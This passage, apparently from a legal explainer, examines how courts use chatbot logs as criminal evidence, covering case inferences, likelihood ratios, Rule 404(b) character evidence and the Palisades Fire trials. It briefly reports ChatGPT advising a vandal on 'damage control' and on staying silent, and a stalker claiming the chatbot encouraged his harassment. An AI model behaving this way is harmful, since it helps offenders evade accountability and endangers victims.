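In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert in most cases, but decided to study it further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By November, officials were slowly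 moving toward shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Even if the rule took effect, it would probably not apply to Bell's log when prosecutors offer it to show what she typed. Her prompts are her own words, and repeating them in court requires no expertise. ChatGPT's replies would also fall outside the rule if prosecutors offered them only to show what she had read. The rule would apply if prosecutors offered the output about untraceable fires as proof that investigators cannot trace such fires, because only an expert witness could give that opinion. It could also apply to a provider's automated safety score if a party used the score to prove that a user was dangerous.

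## What prosecutors use chatbot queries to prove

After a judge admits a chat log, prosecutors still have to explain what it proves. A prompt is seldom a crime in itself, so it matters only if jurors can infer something from it. They might infer from a question about sleeping pills that the user knew the pills could kill, or from a question about smashed windscreens that the user had damaged the cars.

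The table sorts five cases by what prosecutors or judges inferred from the log, and separates allegations from findings. A guilty plea establishes that the defendant committed the offence, but normally without a ruling on what the log proved.

| Case | Inference from the log | Charge | Stage or outcome | Has a court accepted the inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hisham Abugharbieh, Florida | He was planning to kill and hide a body | Two counts of first-degree murder | No plea as of spring 2026 | No, it is an allegation |
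| Kim So-young, South Korea | She knew the drugs could kill | Murder and injury | Life sentence, August 2026; both sides appealed | Yes, the trial court |
| Ryan Schaefer, Missouri | He had damaged the cars | Felony property damage | Guilty plea; five years' probation | No ruling |
| Brett Dadig, Pennsylvania | He meant to go on harassing women | Cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats | Guilty plea; nearly four years in prison | No ruling |
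| Former boyfriend of Aurora Tila, Italy | He had been stalking her | Murder | 17 years, cut to 15 on appeal | Yes, the trial court |

The table leaves out a 2024 murder trial in Virginia. Levenson calls a conversation with Snapchat's chatbot "key evidence" in that trial, but does not quote the conversation or report the verdict.

### Planning and knowledge of the risk

Two University of South Florida graduate students, Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, went missing in April 2026. Days before they disappeared, according to the prosecutors' affidavit, Abugharbieh, a roommate of one of them, asked ChatGPT about putting a human in a garbage bag and a dumpster. Officials later found Limon's body in a garbage bag. The question is damaging because, if Abugharbieh is innocent, he happened to ask it shortly before someone else disposed of Limon's body in a similar way.

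Other queries in the affidavit are weaker evidence of planning. On 19 April, after the disappearances, Abugharbieh allegedly asked, "Will my neighbors hear my gun". If the students were already dead, that question cannot show that he was planning to kill them. Four days later he allegedly asked what "missing endangered adult" means, which a worried roommate would have had as much reason to ask as a killer.

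In the South Korean case, the court used ChatGPT queries to decide what the defendant knew. Kim So-young, aged 20, gave men drinks laced with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The Seoul court convicted her of murdering two men and injuring three, and acquitted her of injuring another, according to The Korea Times' *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026). Police first treated the case as one of injury. *Kim So-young Sentenced to Life Imprisonment* (Kim Dong-hyun, 2026) reports that they changed the charge to murder after discovering that she had asked an AI system whether taking sleeping pills with alcohol could kill.

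*Do People Die from Sleeping Pills?* (Na Eun-jung, 2026) describes Kim's conversations with ChatGPT, as set out in the judgment. In December 2025, just after one man lost consciousness and went to hospital, Kim asked whether antidepressants and sleeping pills would show up in a drug test. In January, before meeting another man, she asked whether taking a lot of sleeping pills kills people, and ChatGPT answered that in the worst case it could. She also asked about the penalties for causing death by negligence or abandonment. That same day, she left an unconscious man in a motel, and he died.

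Kim said she had only wanted to put the men to sleep so that they would not touch her. The court could find her guilty of murder without finding that she wanted them dead, because South Korean law also recognizes *conditional intent*, which means foreseeing that someone may die and accepting it. US law has no exact equivalent, although many states treat a killing as murder if the killer showed extreme indifference to human life.

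ChatGPT's reply mattered as much as Kim's question. Someone who wanted to avoid killing anyone might also ask whether sleeping pills are dangerous, but would then be unlikely to slip them into a stranger's drink. The question was incriminating because of the order of events, which the log's timestamps helped to establish.

### Admissions after the event

Ryan Schaefer opened ChatGPT about ten minutes after leaving the Missouri car park where he had damaged 17 cars, according to police records described in Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026). He first asked what would happen if he had smashed multiple cars, then admitted breaking the glass on random vehicles. He also typed, "Is there any way they could know it was me". That question assumes he did it, whereas an innocent student might ask about the penalty for vandalism.

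The 30-page log contains a lot of advice from ChatGPT to Schaefer, including that "what matters now is damage control" and that he should stop discussing the incident because messages could become evidence. These outputs are poor evidence of Schaefer's intentions because he did not write them, and he disregarded the advice when he gave officers his phone and password.

Waldvogel and De Vynck report that police arrested the defendant based on his statements to ChatGPT. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether those statements would have been enough to convict him without the location data from his phone. A drunken boast can be false, so an admission is more convincing if it includes a detail that only the culprit is likely to know.

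Questions about getting caught are more ambiguous than admissions. After the man in hospital regained consciousness and said he would go to the police, Kim told ChatGPT she was afraid the police would wrongly think she had drugged him. On its own, that message could have come from an innocent person with a prescription for the same drugs. It was much more incriminating alongside evidence that several men had fallen ill after accepting drinks from her.

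### State of mind in continuing conduct

Stalking usually takes place over weeks or months, so prosecutors have to show a continuing purpose as well as individual acts. Brett Dadig, who recorded a podcast about his search for a wife, harassed 11 women in several US states between May and November 2025. Federal prosecutors alleged that he "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior" (Ward, 2025, *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*).

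Much of the evidence for this came from Dadig himself. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* reports that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend" on his podcast. He also claimed it had told him that the podcast's "haters" would make him money, and that he should keep messaging women and visiting places where the "wife type" gathers. A user's approving repetition of an output in public is better evidence of its effect on him than the output alone. But Dadig may have misquoted ChatGPT or left out the prompts that led to its replies, and only the log could show whether he did.

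He pleaded guilty to 11 of the 14 counts in March 2026. U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) mentions that he relied on a chatbot's advice, but attributes this to the indictment. According to TribLive, his lawyer told the court that he had been severely mentally ill at the time and had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The same conversations could support that account, since a man who believes a chatbot is relaying God's plan for him may be both determined and mentally ill. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reported that the judge sentenced him in October to nearly four years.

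Prosecutors can also use a log to show that a threat was serious, as in the Florida case of Darren Zhou.

### A victim's own questions

Aurora Tila, 13, died in 2024 after her 15-year-old former boyfriend threw her from a balcony in Piacenza, Italy. She had asked an AI system how to recognise a toxic relationship and whether she should leave him, according to Avico (2026), in *Aurora uccisa a 13 anni, ridotta in appello la condanna*. The trial judges gave their reasons in March 2026 and, according to Italian newspapers, concluded that her questions to ChatGPT proved the stalking. OECD's *ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in Aurora Tila Stalking and Murder Case* (2026) collects these reports. According to its computer-generated summary, ChatGPT's outputs documented her distress, but most of the headlines refer to Aurora's questions.

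Her state of mind mattered because Italy's stalking offence requires that the conduct cause serious anxiety or fear, or force the victim to change her habits. She was probably not writing for a court when she asked a chatbot how to tell love from a toxic relationship, so her questions are good evidence that she was distressed. They cannot by themselves show what the boy had done to her. Investigators had other evidence of persecution, and eyewitnesses helped connect him to the killing. He denied it at trial, then confessed in July 2026 during his appeal, according to Ottopagine's *Aurora Tila, l’ex fidanzato confessa in appello* (2026).

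A US court would probably draw a similar line. The hearsay exception for a person's state of mind would let prosecutors use "I'm scared of him" to prove that a victim was afraid, but not "He followed me home yesterday" to prove that he had followed her, because the second statement describes a memory.

### How much a query proves

Lawyers disagree about how clearly a chat log reveals what the user was thinking, and either side can be right depending on the message. Michael Price, an official at the defence lawyers' association, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that with chatbots there is "no guessing at what your thought process is". Jonathan Rinderknecht's lawyer complained to Levenson that prosecutors in the Palisades Fire case wanted jurors to "read a man's mind through a search bar".

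A *likelihood ratio* expresses the difference as a number. It is the chance that a guilty person would write the message, divided by the chance that an innocent person would. A ratio above one supports guilt, one below one supports innocence, and a ratio of one supports neither. US courts treat evidence as relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less probable, so a message can be relevant with a ratio barely above one.

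Suppose police investigating a killing have 200 suspects. Exactly one is guilty, and no evidence yet distinguishes them, so each has a 0.5% chance of being the killer. Police then find one of the messages below in one suspect's chatbot log. All the numbers are invented.

| Message | Chance that the killer would write it | Chance that an innocent suspect would | Likelihood ratio | Chance that this suspect is guilty |
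|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've killed him and left the knife in the sink", typed before anyone finds the body | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| "How long does a body take to decompose?", typed at some point in the previous year | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 | 4 | 2% |

The last column comes from multiplying the odds of guilt by the ratio. The odds start at 1 to 199. The admission raises them to 10,000 to 199, or about 50 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. The question about decomposition raises them only to 4 to 199. In this example the killer is twice as likely to ask that question as to write the admission, but the admission is stronger evidence because hardly any innocent person would write it.

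Even a specific admission can mislead if police find it by searching many people's logs. Suppose they asked a provider to search the logs of a million people, one of whom was the killer. If one innocent person in 100,000 had written something similar as fiction or a joke, about ten innocent people would match. If there was also a one-in-ten chance that the killer had written such a message, someone whose message matched would have about a 1% chance of being guilty. A prosecutor could correctly tell the jury that only one innocent person in 100,000 writes such a message, but jurors might wrongly conclude that the defendant had only a one-in-100,000 chance of being innocent.

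The ratio also depends on which innocent explanation the jury is considering. Shortly before his murder trial, Brian Walshe pleaded guilty to misleading police and illegally disposing of his wife's body, according to Michigan Public (2025). His searches about getting rid of a body then became much less useful for deciding whether he had killed her, because a man who found his wife dead and decided to hide the body might have made the same searches. Prosecutors relied on other evidence too, including his anger over her affair and footage from shops.

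Violent fiction is especially hard to assess. In Massachusetts, a teenager's murder "fantasies" in ChatGPT may become evidence in a family killing case, according to IBTimes UK's *Could ChatGPT Chats Become Court Evidence?* (2026). How much they prove depends partly on how many teenagers write similar things and never hurt anyone. Jurors have no reliable figure for this and may judge the text by how shocking they find it.

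Providers could estimate some of the missing figures, as OpenAI has done for mental health. Court Watch cites a calculation, based on OpenAI's estimates, that around 560,000 people a week may send ChatGPT messages indicating mania or psychosis. A similar count of questions about hiding bodies would give courts a rough idea of how common such questions are among people not suspected of murder.

### Searching a long history

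When investigators search thousands of messages for anything incriminating, they may well find something even if the user is innocent. Suppose an innocent user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per message of writing something that looks sinister out of context. If the messages are independent, the chance that a history of *n* messages contains at least one that looks sinister is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 messages, 63% for 1,000, and 99.97% for 8,000, roughly the number investigators reviewed in the Palisades Fire case. A history of 8,000 messages would contain eight sinister-looking ones on average.

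Finding one such message in a history of that length therefore proves almost nothing. Even if every guilty person had written at least one, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.9997, or 1.0003. Prosecutors who show the jury only that message may make it seem far more significant than it is.

The number of sinister messages could be more informative. Suppose innocent users averaged eight in a history of 8,000 messages and guilty users averaged 16. Finding 16 would then favour guilt by about 22 to 1, but finding eight would favour innocence by about 12 to 1. A jury that heard only those eight messages, without knowing the average for innocent users, would probably treat them as evidence of guilt.

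Real messages are not independent, since someone who asks one question about poison often asks several more. If sinister messages came in groups of four, the innocent user would still average eight, but the chance of having at least one would fall to about 86%. Jurors also shouldn't treat each question in a single conversation as separate evidence, because four questions about poison may all have come from one evening of writing a detective story.

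Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT over about 13 months, Orlando Weekly reported. He has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) describes conversations about whether the Oklahoma City bombing was justified, how the American Revolution differed from terrorism, and terrorist plots in the video game *Call of Duty*. A history student or a keen gamer could have asked any of these questions.

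The messages from the day of the attack are much harder to explain innocently. About two hours before the attack, Ikner asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. Three minutes before it began, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*. The content and timing of the shotgun question would make it incriminating even among 100,000 other messages.

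Investigators can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which period matters. If they look only at ten messages from the hour before a crime, an innocent user at the same 1-in-1,000 rate has about a 1% chance of having written something sinister. But a narrow period may exclude evidence of planning from months earlier. If prosecutors search the whole history, jurors need to know how many messages they searched and how they chose the ones they presented.

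### Logs that help the defence

A log can support an innocent explanation, but how strongly depends on when and why the user gave that explanation. Darron Lee, a former professional football player charged with murdering his girlfriend in Tennessee, told ChatGPT that she had "stabbed herself" and asked what to do. Black Enterprise (2026) reports that he sent the messages the day before police found her body, and that prosecutors revealed them at a preliminary hearing. His lawyers could argue that he was describing what he believed had happened, and prosecutors could reply that he was trying out a cover story.

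An innocent man and a guilty one might both have written those words, so they barely help the jury choose between the two accounts. The physical evidence is more useful, because police found a broken neck, a severe brain injury and a bite mark as well as stab wounds. An innocent explanation would be stronger evidence if the user had typed it before he had any reason to fear an investigation.

The rest of a log can also supply a harmless reason for a question. A nurse who asks about fatal doses might have asked about nursing exams the same evening. In Kim's case, the question that helped convict her of murder also suggested that she hadn't already known the drugs could kill. The court accepted that she might not have known of the risk at first.

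The absence of planning is usually weaker evidence than its presence. In the earlier example, one killer in five and one innocent suspect in 20 asked about decomposition. If the other evidence made guilt and innocence equally likely, learning that the suspect had asked would raise the chance of guilt from 50% to 80%, while learning that the suspect had not asked would lower it only to 46%, because most killers do not ask either.

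The absence of a chatbot query matters more if the crime required research. Suppose the killer used an obscure poison, and 80% of people who kill this way would have asked a chatbot about it first, compared with 5% of innocent suspects. A complete log with no such question would then lower a 50% chance of guilt to 17%. The defence would also have to show that the suspect had not researched the poison elsewhere, such as in a library book or on another person's phone.

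## Character, propensity and unfair prejudice

A long chat history can reveal what a person is like as well as what he did or planned. Jurors who read a defendant's angry or violent messages may decide that he is the kind of man who would commit the crime, and convict him partly for that reason. US courts forbid this reasoning, but they often admit the same messages for another purpose, such as proving a motive.

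### The ban and the permitted purposes

A *propensity inference* is a conclusion about someone's character drawn from his past conduct, and then a conclusion from his character that he probably did the act in question. For example, a juror might reason that the defendant has been in fights, so he is violent, so he probably started this one. Rule 404(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars character evidence offered for that purpose. Such evidence can be informative, since people who have been violent are more likely than others to be violent again. The Supreme Court explained in *Michelson v. United States* (1948) that courts exclude it because jurors give it too much weight and may judge the defendant on his general record instead of the particular charge.

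Rule 404(b) applies the ban to "any other crime, wrong, or act", meaning conduct outside the charged offence. But prosecutors may use the same conduct to prove something else. *Character Assassination* (Capra and Richter, 2018) lists motive, opportunity, intent, preparation, plan, knowledge, identity and lack of accident among the rule's examples. If a burglar had asked ChatGPT how to open a particular model of safe, the prompt would show that he knew how, without jurors needing to think that he was dishonest by nature.

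Prosecutors must tell the defence that they plan to use evidence of this kind. They once had to disclose only its "general nature", and some courts accepted notices that neither described the act nor explained its relevance. The committee note in *2020-2021 Updates to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explains that, since December 2020, the notice must be in writing and must normally arrive early enough before trial for the defendant to respond. The notice must also state the permitted purpose and the reasoning behind it. For a chat log, a useful notice would identify particular prompts, because an export of 8,000 messages would leave the defence to guess which ones mattered.

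Even if the purpose is proper, the judge can exclude evidence under Rule 403 when its value is *substantially* outweighed by a risk such as unfair prejudice, confusion of the issues or wasted time. On unfair prejudice, the Supreme Court in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) was concerned with evidence that lures jurors into convicting on some ground other than proof of the charged offence. Evidence is not unfairly prejudicial just because it hurts the defendant, as a confession does. The word "substantially" favours admission, so jurors will normally see a message whose value and risk are about equal.

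If the judge admits evidence for one purpose only, either side can ask for a *limiting instruction*, which tells jurors how they may and may not use the evidence.

### Is typing a prompt an "act"?

Typing is an act in the ordinary sense, but Rule 404(b) covers only acts other than the crime itself. Ryan Schaefer's messages about the car windows he had just smashed were admissions to the charged offence, so the rule would not have excluded them. Prosecutors can also argue that a message was part of the same events as the crime. They could make that argument about Jonathan Rinderknecht's question about cigarettes, which he typed while the Palisades hillside was burning. The rule is harder to apply to prompts typed weeks or months earlier on another subject.

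Rule 404(a) bars character evidence in any form, so an old prompt cannot be used as character evidence even if a prosecutor argues that it is only a thought put into words and not an act. The label matters mainly because the notice duty appears in Rule 404(b), which gives defence lawyers a reason to call prompts acts. In a federal case described by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine (2025), a defendant complained that he had not received proper notice about his past threats, his statements of suicidal thoughts and his statements about sex, all of which are things people also tell chatbots.

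The most relevant appeals court decision for a trial in Los Angeles is probably *United States v. Curtin* (2007), from the federal appeals court that covers California. Kevin Curtin had travelled to Las Vegas to meet someone who had claimed in online chats to be a 14-year-old girl. He said he had expected an adult who was role-playing. Officers found stories about adults having sex with children on his handheld computer, and prosecutors offered some of them to show what he intended. The court treated the stories as Rule 404(b) evidence and held that they could be relevant to intent. Since the rule applied to stories Curtin had on a device, it should also apply to a defendant's request that a chatbot write one.

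Curtin still won a new trial, because the trial judge had admitted the stories without reading all of them. The court thought a judge could not weigh their value against the risk of prejudice without knowing what was in them. A judge weighing a chatbot conversation would likewise need to read it, since a prosecutor's summary could leave out the passage that makes it prejudicial.

### How "motive" can hide a character argument

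A genuine motive explains why this person would commit this crime. A café owner in debt has a reason to burn down her insured café, even if she has never broken the law. Jurors can follow that argument without judging her character.

Other arguments use the word "motive" or "intent" but depend on character. In *The Misuse of Rule 404(b) on the Issue of Intent*, Sonenshein considers a prosecutor who offers a defendant's earlier drug use to prove the defendant's intent in a later drug incident. The earlier use is evidence of that intent only if the defendant's behaviour follows an unchanging pattern, so Sonenshein concludes that there is "no propensity-free chain" between the two.

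The Palisades prompts could support either sort of argument. According to Bloomberg Law, a federal agent testified that Rinderknecht had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for pictures that combined wealth inequality with mass devastation. Prosecutors could permissibly argue that he resented the rich and so had a reason to burn one of the city's richest neighbourhoods. But jurors could also reason, impermissibly, that he enjoyed thinking about fire and was therefore more likely to start one.

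At the first trial, the prosecution came close to the forbidden propensity argument. Its opening statement attributed a trait to Rinderknecht, portraying him as "a bit obsessed with fire", in the words of *Jury hears opening statements in Palisades Fire trial* (Futterman, 2026), and mentioned a French rap song that he had played repeatedly. WOKV reported that the prosecution also told jurors he wanted "revenge against society". A grudge that broad can explain a crime against almost anyone, so it is hard to distinguish from a bad character.

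Details about the time and place made the motive more specific. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former L.A. Resident Found Guilty of Federal Charges* (2026) describes the defendant's anger at having no companion on New Year's Eve and his drive to a neighbourhood where he had once lived with a former lover.

Proving motive is a legitimate use of evidence, but it does not justify showing jurors everything that supports the motive. Justin Ross Harris's young son died after Harris left him in a hot car in Georgia in 2014, and prosecutors said Harris had done it deliberately so that he could pursue other women. They showed jurors many of his sexual messages, including some to underage girls. In *Harris v. State* (2022), Georgia's Supreme Court accepted that some evidence of his affairs was relevant to motive, but it overturned the murder conviction because much of the rest added little to the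 motive theory and was highly prejudicial. A chat history that contains hundreds of variations on one complaint could easily raise the same problem.

Federal appeals courts differ on how closely a trial judge must examine the reasoning behind evidence of other acts. In *United States v. Gomez* (2014), the Seventh Circuit required judges to ask how the evidence proves the permitted point without relying on propensity. The Ninth Circuit instead requires that the evidence bear on a material point, not be too old, be strong enough to show that the defendant did the other act and, in some cases, involve conduct similar to the crime. A prompt could meet all of these requirements and still be relevant only because of what it suggests about the user's character. Similarity can increase the danger, since jurors most readily infer a propensity from conduct that resembles the crime. Klein finds this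 weakness in every federal appeals court in *The (Mis)application of Rule 404(b) Heuristics* and argues that their tests "do not actually test for" propensity evidence.

### Rap lyrics and other violent writing

Courts have dealt with violent writing before, most often with rap lyrics. At Vonte Skinner's trial for attempted murder in New Jersey, a detective read jurors 13 pages of Skinner's lyrics, some of which he had written years before the shooting. The state's Supreme Court held in *State v. Skinner* (2014) that the jury should not have heard them. The court accepted that writing about violence is neither a crime nor a wrong, but it applied New Jersey's version of Rule 404(b) because of how jurors might use the lyrics. It pointed out that nobody assumes Bob Marley really shot the sheriff he sang about, and it required a strong connection between the details of a lyric and the details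 of the crime.

Maryland's highest court found such a connection in *Montague v. State* (2020). The defendant had performed a rap over a jail telephone before his murder trial, and someone posted the recording on Instagram. It contained details that matched the killing, as well as threats against people who talked to the police.

Since 2023, a California statute has required state judges to treat creative work as having minimal value as evidence unless the defendant made it close to the time of the crime, it is sufficiently similar to the crime, or it contains details that are not public. The statute covers visual art and literature as well as music, so a prompt for a "dystopian painting" might well qualify. Rinderknecht could not rely on the statute because he was on trial in federal court. It might have helped him, since he wrote that prompt more than five months before the fire and it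 contained nothing that only the arsonist would know. Prosecutors would have argued that the prompt was similar to the crime because it described a burning forest.

Violent fantasies admitted as evidence may still not prove a crime. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, chatted online about kidnapping, killing and eating women, and a jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and an appeals court agreed in *United States v. Valle* (2015), because the supposedly real plans were too hard to distinguish from chats that were admittedly fantasy.

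### What jurors heard in the Palisades Fire trials

Rinderknecht's lawyers first tried to suppress everything investigators found with their warrants, including ChatGPT images on his phone. *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images* (Clough, 2026) reports that Judge Anne Hwang refused on 15 April 2026. She ruled only that the search was lawful, and on 20 May she kept the images from the jury on other grounds.

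Jurors still learned what Rinderknecht had asked for. The distinction between the prompts and the images makes sense under Rule 403, because under *Old Chief* judges should consider whether other evidence can prove the same point with less prejudice. If the images showed resentment of the rich, his own words showed it at least as well. A picture of a burning city mainly adds emotional force, particularly for Los Angeles jurors who had watched their own city burn. The software had also determined much of what each picture contained, so the prompts were better evidence of his thinking.

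Hwang also excluded evidence that Rinderknecht had burned a Bible and had threatened to burn down his sister's house. The evidence about the Bible was his own statement to ChatGPT. Someone who burns a Bible at home may be angry at a church or at his family, but that anger does not give him a motive to set fire to a hillside. The threat is harder to dismiss because it concerned arson, but it would have helped the prosecution mainly by suggesting that a man who threatens to burn one thing will burn another.

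| Evidence | Permitted argument | Character argument | Result at the first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for burning cities | He resented the rich and had a reason to attack them | He was fascinated by fire | Jurors heard them |
| The AI-generated images | The same | The same, with more emotional force | Excluded |
| The burned Bible | Little beyond general anger | He burns things | Excluded |
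| The threat to his sister's house | Perhaps his state of mind | He is the kind of person who commits arson | Excluded |
| Passengers' accounts of his mood | He was angry around the time of the fire | He was unpleasant or dangerous | Allowed, within limits |

Hwang allowed evidence of how Rinderknecht had behaved around the time of the fire, but on 12 June she admonished the lawyers for straying into his general character during testimony, as Luciano-Adams reported. Brennan White, who was Rinderknecht's passenger about 24 hours after the fire started, told jurors that Rinderknecht had "'incel' energy", a reference to men who are bitter about being unable to find a partner. White also recalled him swearing about Donald Trump and remarking that "humanity is crumbling", according to Bloomberg's *Uber Rider Describes Palisades Fire Suspect’s ‘Incel Energy’*. Hwang said his political views were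 not part of the case.

The chat evidence raised the same difficulty. iNFOnews' *Prosecutors paint Palisades Fire suspect as a premeditated arsonist in opening statements* reports that jurors heard Rinderknecht had vented to ChatGPT around New Year's Eve while sending angry messages to a woman he had dated, and that he was "consistently showing anger and frustration". Anger on the night of a fire is reasonable evidence of motive, but evidence of months of anger relates more to his character.

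The ban on character evidence also restricts the defence. *2nd Circ. Clarifies When Prior Good Acts May Be Admissible* (Maimin, Algor and Moore, 2026) explains that courts have used Rule 404(b) to exclude past good conduct offered to suggest that a defendant acted lawfully. Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, could properly stress the absence of arson searches. But if he had ignored Hwang's warning and suggested that his client had never threatened to burn anything, he would have done what lawyers call *opening the door*, giving prosecutors a good reason to ask Hwang to admit the threat after all.

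Jurors may have struggled to follow Hwang's instruction to consider the ChatGPT records on motive, state of mind or intent but not on the central arson claims. Rinderknecht denied starting the fire, so the main dispute was over who, if anyone, had started it. His state of mind mattered to that dispute only if it made him more likely to be the culprit. Jurors could take the instruction to mean that a motive supports other evidence but cannot prove arson by itself, or that the records had no bearing on whether he did it. The second reading would leave them with little use for the evidence.

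### Two juries, two results

The first jury told Hwang in June that it could not agree. Prosecutors wanted her to send the jurors back to keep deliberating, but she worried that this could seem coercive, The LA Local reported. One of the ten jurors who favoured acquittal gave her name as Syrena and told reporters, "There's just not enough proof," according to KEYT.

The second trial began on 2 November, and the jury deliberated for about two and a half days before convicting Rinderknecht. He faces up to 40 years in prison. MyNewsLA's *Ex-Uber Driver Convicted in Palisades Fire Arson Trial* (2026) quotes a juror, Cameron, who at first thought Rinderknecht was not guilty. Cameron said "the strongest evidence was the defendant's own testimony" that he was on the hill and neither smelled a fire nor saw fireworks. Cameron added that nobody else had been there and that Rinderknecht had a lighter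 because he smoked. The "testimony" may have been Rinderknecht's eight-hour interview with investigators, in which prosecutors said he had lied.

The different results do not show whether the ChatGPT records helped or hurt the prosecution, because much else had changed. Prosecutors had dropped one of the three charges and rewritten another to cover only the first, smaller fire. Abel (2026), in *Rinderknecht retrial about to begin in Los Angeles*, reported that prosecutors also wanted jurors told not to consider whether firefighters had put that fire out properly, and that Haney expected new tests of the lighter to be important. Abel (2026), in *Jury starts deliberations in Palisades Fire case after trial temporarily halted*, reported that Hwang paused the trial to deal with a dispute over whether the defence had withheld material from one of its fire experts.

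At the retrial, prosecutor Matt O'Brien still described Rinderknecht as consumed by anger, loneliness and a thirst for revenge. It is unclear whether the second jury saw the same prompts as the first. Even if it did, two juries can disagree about identical evidence. Jurors' own explanations may also be wrong, since a juror influenced by a defendant's unpleasant messages might sincerely believe that the lighter had persuaded him.

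### Do jurors follow the instruction?

In experiments, people often use character evidence in the way the judge has told them not to. For their 1985 study *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks gave 160 adults a summary of a criminal trial. Some were told that the defendant had a previous conviction and that they could use it only to decide whether to believe him. When he had no record, 43% voted to convict. This rose to 53% when he had a previous conviction for a different crime, 60% when it was for perjury and 75% when it was for the same crime he was now charged with.

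Participants reacted most strongly to a previous conviction for the same crime, which is most relevant to propensity, although the instruction should have led them to react most strongly to perjury, which is most relevant to honesty. Ratings of the defendant's credibility hardly changed. With about 40 people in each group, the gap between no record and a conviction for the same crime is uncertain, but it is probably between 12 and 53 percentage points.

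Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans (2009) found similar evidence in a study of more than 300 real criminal trials in four large US jurisdictions. Juries appeared to rely on a criminal record to convict when the other evidence was too weak to support a conviction. The record made less difference in strong cases, as one would expect if the jury was going to convict anyway. This kind of study cannot fully separate the effect of the record from the effects of other differences between the cases.

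Instructions to ignore evidence altogether do not work reliably either. Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence affected verdicts even when a judge told jurors to disregard it. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why they should. This suggests that a judge who tells jurors to consider a prompt only as evidence of motive could improve the instruction by explaining that many people write violent things to chatbots and never hurt anyone.

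Experiments on lyrics may be a closer comparison for chat logs than experiments on prior convictions. Stuart Fischoff (1999) found that a young man's violent rap lyrics damaged students' opinion of him more than a murder charge did. In a 2016 study, Adam Dunbar, Charis Kubrin and Nicholas Scurich showed people the lyrics of an old folk song and told some it was rap and others it was country. Those told it was rap found the words more offensive and took them more literally. A prompt often has no genre label, and jurors who have never used a chatbot for fiction may be quick to read it as a statement of intent.

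All of these experiments simplify what a real jury does. Many participants read a short summary and decided alone, whereas real jurors spend days on the evidence and can correct one another. The first Palisades jury heard a lot about Rinderknecht's anger, and ten of its members still voted to acquit him.

### Proposals to change Rule 404(b)

Hillel Bavli, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, argues that judges regularly admit character evidence under another name. In *Trial by Character* (2026), he found that as many as 40–48% of admissions under Rule 404(b) misapplied the rule, and that the 2020 amendment had not solved the problem. One common mistake, which he calls the *permitted-purpose fallacy*, is to admit evidence because it relates to a purpose the rule permits, such as intent, without noticing that it proves intent only through an inference about character.

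Someone who thinks a pattern of similar behaviour can prove intent without any appeal to character would count fewer mistakes than he does. But the explanation fits chat logs well, because almost any emotional message relates in some way to motive or state of mind, and both are permitted purposes for admitting evidence.

Bavli would reword Rule 404(b)(2) to make clear that the listed purposes do not excuse character reasoning. In *An Objective-Chance Exception to the Rule Against Character Evidence* (2022), he also sets out a limited exception for the *doctrine of chances*, which concerns coincidences that are hard to explain innocently. In a famous English case from 1915, three of George Smith's wives had drowned in the bath. One such death might be an accident, but three are very unlikely to be. A modern equivalent might be a man who asked a chatbot about a rare poison shortly before each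 of three relatives died of it. Bavli thinks this argument does involve character, though courts often say it does not, and that it deserves an explicit exception because it is unusually strong.

Bavli's *Character Evidence as a Conduit for Implicit Bias* (2023) argues that character evidence can bring jurors' unconscious biases into the verdict, in addition to the usual concern that jurors will give it too much weight or punish the defendant for his past. If so, jurors might treat two defendants differently even though both typed the same violent prompt.

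Opponents of a stricter rule argue that some crimes leave little evidence except the defendant's pattern of behaviour, and Congress relaxed the ban for sexual offences in 1994 partly for that reason. The Justice Department opposed broader restrictions when the rules committee considered them before the 2020 amendment, and the committee settled for stronger notice requirements. Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen (2011) doubted that hiding a criminal record from jurors does much good, because they may guess that a defendant who stays silent has one. This argument is weaker for chat logs, because few jurors would guess that a defendant had asked for pictures of a burning city.

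The latest evidence amendments that the committee published for comment, on 14 August 2026, concern Rules 104 and 902, not Rule 404 (U.S. Courts, *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms*, 2026). The public can comment until 15 February 2027. The change to Rule 104 could still affect how judges discuss past acts, because it would remove the term "conditional relevance", which the committee considers confusing (Berman, *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, 2026). The Supreme Court relied on that concept in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), when it held that a judge may admit evidence of another act if a reasonable jury could find that the defendant did it. If the other act is writing a prompt, there must be enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the defendant typed it.

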